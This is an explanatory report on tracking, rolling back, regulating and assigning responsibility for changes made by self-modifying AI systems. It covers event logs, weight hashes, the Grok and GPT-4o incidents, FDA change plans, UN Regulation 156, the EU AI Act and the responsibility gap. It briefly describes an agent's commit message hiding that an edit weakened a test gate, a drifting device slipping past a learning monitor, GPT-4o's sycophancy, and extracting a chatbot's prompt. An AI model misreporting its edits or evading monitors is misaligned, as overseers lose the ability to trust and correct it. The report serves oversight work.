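A commit message is free text, and Git does not check whether it is accurate. An agent's message "removed a slow test" may be true but leave out that the edit also made the gate easier to pass, so reviewers have to check the system's stated reasons against other evidence. Change manifests that predict an edit's effects are more useful than plain messages because later tests can contradict those predictions.

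Event-sourced agents provide more of that other evidence. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework that records every model call, tool call, result and rule change in an append-only log. The program works out the agent's current state by replaying the log from the beginning. Each entry names what produced it and any earlier entry that triggered it. In a demonstration, the system researched three sample companies for an investor, using prerecorded model answers and tool results. The log had 671 entries, covering 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a reader could trace every statement in the final memos to the model request that produced it.

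A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so ActiveGraph records each answer and reuses it in a replay. Replaying a log twice therefore gives the same state. In a strict replay, the program runs each component again and stops at the first entry that differs from the record. This catches, for example, a component that read the computer's clock instead of the recorded time. Investigators can also fork a run by copying the log up to a chosen entry, changing something and letting the agent continue. If they change a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onwards need to run again.

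A replay can show which requests and answers led up to an edit, but not why the model produced those answers. A single fork cannot establish what a change did, because the model generates new answers after the branching point. Investigators need repeated runs, as they do for any test of an agent's edits.

Nakajima suggests that self-improving agents could use forks to test their own edits, and that an operator could replay a run as it was before an edit. This is plausible, since the log records a rule change like any other entry. However, Nakajima did not build or evaluate such an agent. Log length would also be a practical problem for long-lived agents, because ActiveGraph cannot shorten a log and must replay every entry, even if there are a million.

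### Weight changes that nobody can read

A log can record a change to a model's weights in full without making the change easier to understand. Regulators of measuring instruments already face this problem. EU law requires devices such as taximeters to keep evidence of any intervention in their software, usually a hash of the program. If a device kept learning, every adjustment would produce a new hash and require a new approval.

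*Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules*, by Esche, Ho and colleagues, describes international guidance from 2023 under which a device can stay in use after it has learned something. To allow this, the manufacturer identifies the network's structure by version control, hashes the weights after each change, and stores the weights outside the device.

The hash shows that the weights changed but not by how much, since an adjustment in the last decimal place alters it as completely as full retraining does. Inspectors who doubt a measurement still need access to the stored weights to test whether a network using them measures within the legal limits.

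The archive also grows with every change. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so a year of daily versions would fill about 5 terabytes. If 1,000 units each learned separately, the operator would need about 5,000 terabytes a year.

Esche and colleagues, who include researchers at Germany's national metrology institute, propose watching the device's behaviour instead. A second network, the monitor, learns to predict the device's outputs and raises a warning if its predictions become noticeably less accurate (in their experiments, they tolerated a 3% drop). The monitor does not need the device's weights, and one extra model takes much less storage than an archive of old ones. But the monitor keeps learning from the device's latest outputs as long as its predictions are accurate enough. If the device got worse slowly, the monitor could learn each small decline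 as normal and never raise a warning.

### What else may have changed

People review source code, but a faulty or compromised build can add something no reviewer saw to the program that computers run. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* adds that when several independent parties do this and get the same result, any copy that differs becomes suspect.

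Few developers could offer the same assurance that a model's weights came only from the stated data and code. The rounding differences that make a model's answers vary also occur during training, where each step builds on the one before. Unless the developers fix the order of every calculation, nobody can retrain the model and get identical weights, so an outsider cannot confirm where the weights came from.

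Even with a reproducible build, an auditor needs proof of which version a particular computer was running. Some computers contain a protected chip that records the hash of each program as it starts and signs the list with a key that ordinary software cannot read. The auditor can compare these hashes with those of the approved version. For a self-modifying agent, the list also has to include whatever the agent loads later, such as a new skill it has written.

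Parts of an agent are often outside the repository. Its notes may be in a database, and its model and search engine may run on other companies' servers. The operator can hash the notes but not a supplier's model. It can record only the model's answers and the name and version the supplier reports, and the supplier may change the model without changing either the name or the version.

The agent should also not keep its own log. An operator can send each entry to a separate computer where the agent can add entries but not change old ones. The agent could still leave a change out, so the program that loads new versions should refuse any version whose hash is missing from the separate log.

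### Grok's published prompts

In 2025, xAI twice had to explain changes to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. People made these changes, but a system that edits its own prompt raises the same questions about the change log.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic, according to a company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI could tell when the change took effect and what it did, and restored the previous prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports. Its records did not prevent the change, because whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review, Newsday reported. The public did not learn who that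 was, as the headline *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* indicates.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that anyone could review each change, and it promised stricter checks. Over the weekend of 4 July, it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders could read this instruction, but Grok still went on to post antisemitic comments and invoke Hitler, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes.

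xAI attributed the posts to a different change, made on 7 July to code that fed into Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions it blamed included a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line does not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public repository by hand, so the published prompt could differ from the one in use. Willison recommended updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Outsiders would still have to trust that the automatic copy was complete, unless they could check it against a hash from the running system.

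Asking the chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable check either. One user appeared to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, from the chatbot, but Willison noted that the chatbot might have found the ordinary Grok's prompt by searching the web.

### The server that missed an update

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after one of its eight order-routing servers missed an update. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), published by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, gives the details.

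Knight's servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was preparing the servers for a new trading programme, with new code meant to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

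Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

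While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse, because new orders still carried the flag and so started Power Peg on those servers too. The earlier version they had restored was safe only while no incoming order used the flag in its new sense.

Afterwards, investigators could establish which server had missed the update, which old function it ran and which orders had triggered it. The SEC concluded that a simple second check could have prevented the accident. A program that compared the hashes of the code on all eight servers would have found the mismatched server in seconds, but somebody would still have had to act on the result. Before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody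 acted on them.

*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the web engineering blog Kitchen Soap, argues that the SEC's order cannot serve as a post-mortem, which has to explain how an accident happened. The order establishes that Knight had no written procedure for checking updates to these servers, but it does not explain why staff had come to work without one when other groups in the firm had such procedures.

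### Why rollback does not undo a change

Rollback restores an earlier version of the files, but a complete repair also requires removing the change's effects elsewhere in the system. An earlier version's failure-free hours count as safety evidence again only if the whole system has returned to the state it was in during those hours.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could reverse its own changes to a harness. For each change, the model also had to write instructions for recording the relevant parts of the old state and a recovery program for restoring them.

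One such change sets a timeout, the number of seconds the agent waits for a reply, to 60. If the old value was 30, the changed harness no longer contains it, so the system must have recorded it beforehand, along with whether a timeout existed at all. If there was none, the recovery program has to delete the setting, because restoring any number would leave a timeout that wasn't there originally. A program that always writes back 30 would work on the harness it was written for and fail on most others.

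The researchers tried the recovery programs on 40 harness states hidden from the model. Half resembled the states used in development, and half differed in structure. A program had to succeed on at least 19 of the 20 states in each half. The model produced a change that improved the harness's capability in 478 of 600 tasks, but it could not reliably reverse 197 of those changes (41%). An ordinary gate that tested only whether an edit helped would have accepted all 197.

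Most of these failures came from the language used to write recovery programs, which had operations for restoring settings, prompts, tools and routing, but little else. Suppose a change inserts a rate limiter, which slows down excessive requests, at the front of a chain of programs that handle each request in turn. Undoing this means restoring the order of the chain, and the language had no operation for that. Even a solver with privileged information could reverse only 48 of the 197 changes in this language. The model repaired none of its recovery programs when given general error reports, but repaired 38 when the reports identified exactly what the program had failed to restore.

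Sah and colleagues then added operations for chains, files, network connections and listeners (programs that wait for a particular event). With this richer language and only the general error reports, the model rescued 180 of the 197 changes, raising the number of useful changes it could reverse from 281 to 461 of the 478.

When an operator can copy the affected parts before an edit and restore them later, this works better than EvoUndo. In tests where other changes had affected different parts of the harness, copies succeeded in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. Where other changes had affected the same parts, copies succeeded in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. Either method may therefore fail about half the time when an operator wants to remove one edit and keep others that overlap with it.

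EvoUndo uses a separate program to check the system's own list of what a change affected. The program compares the harness before and after the change and tracks the change's effects at runtime. In a test, it detected every omission in 300 deliberately incomplete lists and raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones. But it covers only the parts of the harness that the researchers modelled, which exclude outside services. If a bad edit has led an agent to send an email or make a payment, no recovery program can reverse that. The operator can only compensate, for instance by asking for the money back.

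When OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, it had a complete earlier version to return to. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and found that the model had become too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

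OpenAI's records showed which version to restore and which changes had gone into the update, but not which changes had caused the problem. Each change, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. To test this, it would probably have had to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes.

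Good records did not prevent the release either. The model did well in OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

Rollback could not undo the advice people had already received. OpenAI has found that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases, and restoring an old model does not by itself delete what the memory saved while the newer model was in use. Anyone investigating a conversation from that Monday would also need to know which model had answered, because OpenAI was still replacing one version with the other.

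## Which regulators let a system change after approval, and on what terms?

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices, cars and reactors allow some changes without a new approval, but usually only if a person can describe the change beforehand and show that it stays within agreed limits. OpenAI, by contrast, could release its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and withdraw it days later without asking a regulator. US medical device law is the most permissive of these regimes, because a company can get a list of future changes approved together with the product. Aviation regulators have postponed the question of systems that keep learning in flight. The EU's AI Act has a rule for systems that keep learning, but that rule does not apply yet.

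### Learned and learning AI in aviation

The FAA lets manufacturers approve minor changes to an aircraft using a method the agency accepts, without first submitting the supporting data. Under its certification rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness.

Airlines also replace their navigation databases, which list runways, routes and radio beacons, every 28 days. Regulators approve the supplier's process for producing the data, not each new database. This resembles auditing the process that produces a self-modifying system's versions, but navigation data are much easier to check. Anyone can compare a runway's recorded position with the published one, but no published source gives the correct value of a neural network's weight.

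The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates learned AI, which stays the same in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assess a learned system during design, and the FAA can then accept it and monitor it in service like other equipment. The designer may collect data in flight, retrain the model and release a new version, but each version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often designers can update a model.

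Nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI before it runs, so engineers would have to show that the learning itself is safe. The FAA's main worry is that the system could learn something false, or something true only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than the version the agency approved. The FAA suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

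The FAA also makes this distinction because aviation regulation relies on designers taking responsibility for their designs. It separates the two kinds of AI by whether the designer directly controls the algorithm or it adapts in use. By that test, an agent that rewrites its own harness in flight would probably count as learning AI even if its weights never changed.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, which stays fixed after training, because they require a system to do its job safely without prescribing how. But engineers lack methods for showing that a learned system does so, since they cannot trace a network's weights to requirements. In 2024, the FAA thought that methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It gave learning AI, which keeps changing in use, a lower priority and expected it to remain at the earliest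 stage of research for more than three years.

The FAA also wants research on run-time assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler backup. It asks why designers should not use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safe performance. Designers can answer that the backup flies less well or handles fewer situations. A regulator would then have to decide whether the main system's better performance justifies the risk that the monitor or the switch fails.

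### Where the aviation rules stand

Engineers who want to put even a frozen model on an aircraft still lack a finished standard. SAE International, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked together since 2019. Their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, would set out a development process for machine learning to supplement existing standards such as DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the planned publication date and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

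According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the first version will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning, which trains a model on examples labeled with the correct answers. The committee's draft also excludes the two most critical levels of airborne equipment, A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE present the ban on learning in use as a way to limit risk. They treat a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A model that changed itself after qualification would differ from the version that was qualified.

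The second version will add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers can train a model this way in a simulator and then freeze it, so adding these techniques would not necessarily allow learning in flight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules. Its first proposal, dated 10 November 2025, sets general requirements for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

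The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a blog for drone pilots, lists online learning systems and systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the proposal's exclusions. A company seeking approval for online learning therefore has no agreed requirements to meet, although the exclusion does not make online learning illegal.

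In its 2024 concept paper, EASA restricted even frozen models. It would at first accept no machine learning parts at levels A or B, because it had little experience with them and lacked ways to show that they met the hardest objectives. It would accept models trained without labelled answers only at level D. A new draft of the paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August, adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be absent.

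EASA sorts AI into levels mainly by how much people supervise it. A system that advises a pilot is at a low level and one that flies without supervision is at the highest, whether or not the system modifies itself after approval. Regulators therefore need a separate rule about change, such as the exclusion of online learning.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes for approval together with the device. Congress gave it explicit authority for this in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA explained in a webinar that changes consistent with an authorised plan need no further application, and that the section covers all kinds of device, not only those with AI.

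Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact.

For example, a manufacturer might write such a plan for a bedside monitor that uses a neural network to detect dangerous heart rhythms. The description would say that the manufacturer will retrain the network every three months on recordings from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The monitor would still serve the same patients and detect the same rhythms.

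The second part, the modification protocol, specifies where the new recordings will come from, how engineers will retrain the network and what the new version must achieve. For example, the new version might have to detect all of 300 dangerous episodes that were not in its training data. By the 3/t rule, that would give 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of such episodes. The protocol also covers how the new version will reach hospitals and what users will be told about it.

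In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. For example, a network that has learned to raise fewer false alarms might let nurses respond faster, but it might also fail to raise some real ones.

If a new version misses one of the 300 episodes, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Because the manufacturer could keep retraining until a version passes by luck, a good protocol also limits the number of attempts or makes the test stricter with each one.

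The plan does not cover every improvement. The manufacturer needs a new submission to use the monitor on newborns, because this changes the device's intended patients. The FDA guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

#### Automatic and local changes

The FDA allows plans to include automatic changes as well as those a person installs. Its guidance asks manufacturers to state whether each change will be automatic or manual, and whether it will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals or patients. A monitor could therefore, in principle, adjust itself to each ward under an approved plan. Its manufacturer would have to show that the protocol works without a person checking each result. It would also have to show that every ward has enough data for the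 test, and a small ward might need years to record 300 dangerous episodes.

Plans suit a system whose possible changes the manufacturer can list in advance. The FDA recommends that the changes be specific, and that the manufacturer be able to verify and validate each one. An agent that invents new tools cannot follow that recommendation the way a network retrained by the same procedure every three months can. Its manufacturer could describe the checks that every new tool must pass, but not the tools themselves. The FDA would then be approving a process with open-ended output, which goes well beyond approving a list of planned modifications.

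Records matter more once several versions of a system share one approval. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the FDA added a section on version control when it first finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in December 2024.

Section 515C also limits bio-creep, in which a series of updates gradually makes products worse. Many US devices reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device. If that earlier device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer of a new device must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a later one. Small declines under one company's plan therefore cannot lower the standard of comparison for the next company's device.

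#### How often manufacturers use plans

The FDA authorised Caption Guidance, one of the first devices with a change plan, in February 2020, before Congress passed section 515C. The software helps nurses and other staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It gives directions for moving the probe and checks whether the image is good enough for a doctor to use. The FDA later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change plan. Updating the device is fairly safe because a cardiologist still interprets the images.

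Plans remain uncommon. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that Brendan O'Leary, a consultant and former FDA official, found roughly three dozen authorisations with plans in the agency's public databases. IntuitionLabs quotes a June 2026 congressional research brief that gives a total of about 1,450 authorised AI devices. O'Leary's count is older, so the number of plans has probably risen since.

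A more recent study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum* also found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use plans (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers call this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices. Some manufacturers may have no changes in mind that would need a new submission. Others may find it cheaper to apply when they know what they want to change than to write and defend a protocol for changes they may never make.

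### Cars and their approved software

Car makers can send new software to vehicles over the air, so an approved car may run a different program a month after it is sold. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, governs such updates in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. In the EU, it has covered all new cars since July 2024.

The regulation requires each manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for identifying, checking and recording updates. An approval authority or its technical service assesses these procedures, and the resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must assess whether each update affects a system that needed approval, such as the steering or brakes. If it does not, the manufacturer can release it without a new approval but must still document it. If the update affects the approved characteristics,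 the manufacturer must go to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one.

The RXSWIN is an identification number that links a car to its approved software. The X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation, so the identification number for steering, which comes under Regulation 79, is the R79SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a register listing all the relevant software versions for each RXSWIN, with data such as hashes for checking that nobody has altered them. The RXSWIN changes when a software change leads to a new or extended approval. Inspectors can read it through the car's standard diagnostic socket.

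Suppose a manufacturer fixes a fault in its lane-keeping software, and the fix changes how hard the car can steer. The manufacturer gets the approval extended, gives the software a new R79SWIN and sends out the update. An inspector who finds the old number in a car knows that the car hasn't received the update.

A car's steering software identification number (R79SWIN) does not contain a hash of the running code, so an inspector also relies on the manufacturer's register and the car's protection against tampering. A car that retrained its own steering network could keep reporting the same R79SWIN while running unapproved weights.

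The regulation defines an update as a package used to upgrade software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. This definition suits a manufacturer that sends the same package to 100,000 cars. If each car learned separately, there would be no package, and the register would need 100,000 entries that changed every day. Fleet learning avoids this problem because the manufacturer collects data from the cars, trains one new model and releases it as an ordinary update. Each car runs static software between releases.

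Cars adjust some settings during use. For instance, engine computers store long-term corrections to the fuel mixture as parts wear. Engineers set the rule for these adjustments and its limits in advance, as they do for an adaptive flight controller.

The US does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and the government can investigate defects and order recalls. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over its driver assistance system and delivered the fix mainly as an over-the-air update. A US manufacturer can therefore change software faster than one that must first have its approval extended, but regulators may learn of a bad change only after accidents.

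### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also lets nuclear operators make some changes without prior approval. Under section 50.59 of its rules, as revised in 1999, an operator needs approval to change a plant's equipment only if the change would alter the licence's technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. For example, it needs approval if the change could cause a kind of accident that the plant's safety analysis does not cover, or more than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction. The operator must record its reasoning and report changes made without approval to the NRC at least every two years.

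The operator has to answer these questions before making the change. If a controller rewrote itself during use, the operator would need to answer them for each edit before it took effect, or argue convincingly that no possible edit could meet any of the criteria. This might be feasible for a system that tunes one setting within a narrow range, but it would be far harder for an agent that writes new code. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules within 18 months, so the criteria may change.

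The UK uses a different method with a similar effect. Under a standard licence condition, nuclear sites must have adequate arrangements to control modifications that may affect safety, and must classify each one by its importance. The regulator can require its consent for the most important ones. A plant that let a safety system modify itself would have to explain how it had classified changes that nobody had seen.

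Nuclear regulators have published little specifically about AI that changes in use. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sorted possible uses by how much the machine decides without people, much as EASA does. In 2024, the US, UK and Canadian regulators published joint principles for developers, which recommended using existing safety engineering where possible, designing the surrounding system to limit the harm from an AI failure, and managing the AI throughout its life. The principles do not include a way to approve a safety system that keeps learning.

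### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with learning systems more directly than the other rules do. It places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include AI safety components in critical infrastructure and in products, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or may have undergone a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider, normally the system's developer, did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. The provider must reassess the system after such a change.

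Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The rule resembles a US change plan, but the Act gives much less detail about what the description must contain. A description such as "the system will improve with experience" would be a weak basis for the exception, because the provider has to determine the changes in performance as well as the changes to the system.

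Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from, and to take measures against any that remain. Suppose a hospital's system selects patients to test for a disease that affects 10% of people in each of two groups of 1,000. It tests 80% of one group and 40% of the other, choosing at random within each, and finds 80 cases in the first and 40 in the second. If it then learns from these records as though the untested patients were healthy, it will estimate the second group's risk at half the first's and may test even fewer of them. The hospital could address this by testing a small random sample from both groups at the same rate and letting the system learn only from that sample.

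These rules do not bind anyone yet. Most high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to the changes in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Some other new rules took effect on 2 December 2026, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026). The Commission's list for that month includes a ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent.

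The Act mostly leaves aircraft and cars to their own regulators, who must take account of only one section of it, Articles 8 to 15, when they write new rules. That section includes the requirements for logs and feedback loops, but not the exception for changes determined in advance, which is in Article 43. If EASA ever allows learning systems, its rules will therefore have to deal with feedback loops, but they do not have to include the exception.

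### How the sectors compare

| Sector | What may change without a new approval | Systems that learn in use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Minor changes, by an accepted method; each new version of an AI model needs its own safety assurance | Outside the first joint standard and EASA's first proposal | The standard and the EASA rules are still drafts |
| Medical devices (US) | Changes described in an authorised plan | Possible in principle, if the plan covers automatic changes | In force, but few manufacturers use plans |
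| Cars (UN Regulation 156) | Updates that do not affect approved characteristics | No specific route; the rules assume that the manufacturer sends each update | In force |
| Nuclear plants (US) | Changes that leave the technical specifications alone and meet none of eight criteria | No specific route | In force, with an overhaul of NRC rules under way |
| High-risk AI (EU) | Changes that are not substantial modifications | Allowed if the provider determined the changes in advance | Not yet applicable |

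In all five sectors, the company usually decides first whether a change needs approval. A self-modifying system would have to make that decision itself, or wait for someone to make it.

### Do approval rules keep known faults in use?

If every correction needs approval, people may go on using a product that its maker knows is faulty. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a flight control function could push the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from a single sensor. The function contributed to a crash in October 2018 that killed 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and Boeing began work on new software. That software was still not in service in March 2019, when a second 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure and killed 157.

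Boeing was still developing the correction, so approval was not the only cause of the delay. The original fault had also passed certification, so one could equally argue that the first review was too weak. After the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020. Grounding protects people while engineers work on a correction, but some products, such as a patient's pacemaker, cannot simply be switched off.

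Whether it is safer to release a correction immediately or review it first depends on how long the review takes and how soon people would notice a bad correction. Suppose a known fault in a medical device harms two patients a month, so that waiting for a six-month review harms 12. Suppose also that one correction in ten introduces a new fault, which harms 20 patients a month until somebody notices it after three months. Releasing corrections immediately then harms six patients on average, half as many as waiting, even if the review catches every bad correction. If the review took only two months, waiting would harm four patients and be safer. If the new fault took a year to notice, immediate release would harm 24 patients on average, and even the six-month review would be safer. The case for review is therefore strongest in high-reliability settings, where failures are rare and take the longest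 to notice.

Regulators can also exempt the corrections that are least likely to do harm. Under FDA guidance from 2017, many manufacturers need no new submission for a software change that only restores the device to its approved specification or only strengthens its security. The first exemption does not help if the specification is wrong, as it was for Ariane 5's inertial unit.

Change plans can shorten the wait for some other corrections. If the bedside monitor misses a dangerous rhythm in patients with pacemakers, its manufacturer could add recordings from such patients to the next retraining, even if it had not foreseen that fault, provided the plan allows new data of that kind. But if the correction requires a new sensor or a different kind of model, the manufacturer would probably have to apply again, and hospitals would have to work around the fault in the meantime.

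## Who answers for a change that the system made to itself?

When an engineer makes a bad change to a product, investigators can ask the engineer to explain it and the company why it let the change through. If a system changes itself, no engineer wrote the change, and everyone involved may have followed the rules. Anyone injured by the change still needs compensation and an explanation, and other people need to know that somebody will prevent a repeat.

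### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. People deserve blame only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer describes in the operating manual what the machine will do, which transfers control to the operator. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because a user shouldn't be expected to foresee that.

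A machine that changes its own rules fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay. Even a proof that the lift will eventually reach the shortest average wait would not rule out such delays, because a machine that learns by trial and error makes mistakes while it learns.

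Matthias doubts that supervision can close the gap. He gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the system. Other machines act too fast for people to follow. He considers it unrealistic to give up the machines, so he concludes that society must find a new way to deal with harm that nobody can be held responsible for.

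Part of his argument depends on neural networks being unreadable. He accepts that people can inspect and correct a system that stores its knowledge as explicit rules. An agent that edits a written rule is closer to that kind of system, so its operator has more control than the lift's operator if someone has time to read the edits.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that people can be responsible for an accident even if they had no control at the moment it happened. A driver who knows she has epilepsy is responsible if she has a seizure and injures a cyclist, because she knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, people who deploy an autonomous system cannot foresee each accident, but they can and should foresee the kinds it may cause.

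The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain when no one could have foreseen the consequences, and self-modification makes such cases more likely. A hospital that lets software edit its dosing rules can foresee wrong doses. But when an agent retrains a shared model, as in Irregular's experiment, the operators of other applications that use the model have little reason to expect the effects.

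The user may also have had no say in deploying the system. The chapter names the user, such as the occupant of a self-driving car, as the most obvious person to hold responsible. But a nurse who follows a program's recommendation usually did not choose the program and may not know that it edits itself. The argument applies better to the managers who bought the program and turned on self-editing.

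### Assigning responsibility in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling responsibility before the agent acts. The person who deploys an agent writes down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and the events that require it to call a person. The deployer then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

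In their example, an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. They ask whether the leader's instructions protected confidentiality as her role required, and whether she inspected and corrected the agent's work, not whether she could have foreseen that message. She owes the people affected an answer even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier.

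This approach works only if the person in the role has real control. Baum and colleagues warn against "oversight theatre", in which people write instructions and keep logs without controlling anything. They conclude that an operator should postpone using a high-risk agent if nobody can properly oversee it. They also expect several people to share responsibility in most cases, because the supplier has to provide a system that people can oversee and the operator has to appoint someone competent to do it.

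### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people use "responsibility gap" for at least four problems. The first, which Matthias described, is a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. The second, in moral accountability, arises when people cannot explain their own actions, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The third, in public accountability, arises when a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens. The fourth, in active responsibility, arises when designers and users do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

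These gaps need different remedies. A patient can receive compensation by law when nobody deserves blame and still not know what happened. A good change log can help a hospital explain a dose, but it does not ensure that anyone checks the dosing rule beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations created gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, because so many people contributed to each decision.

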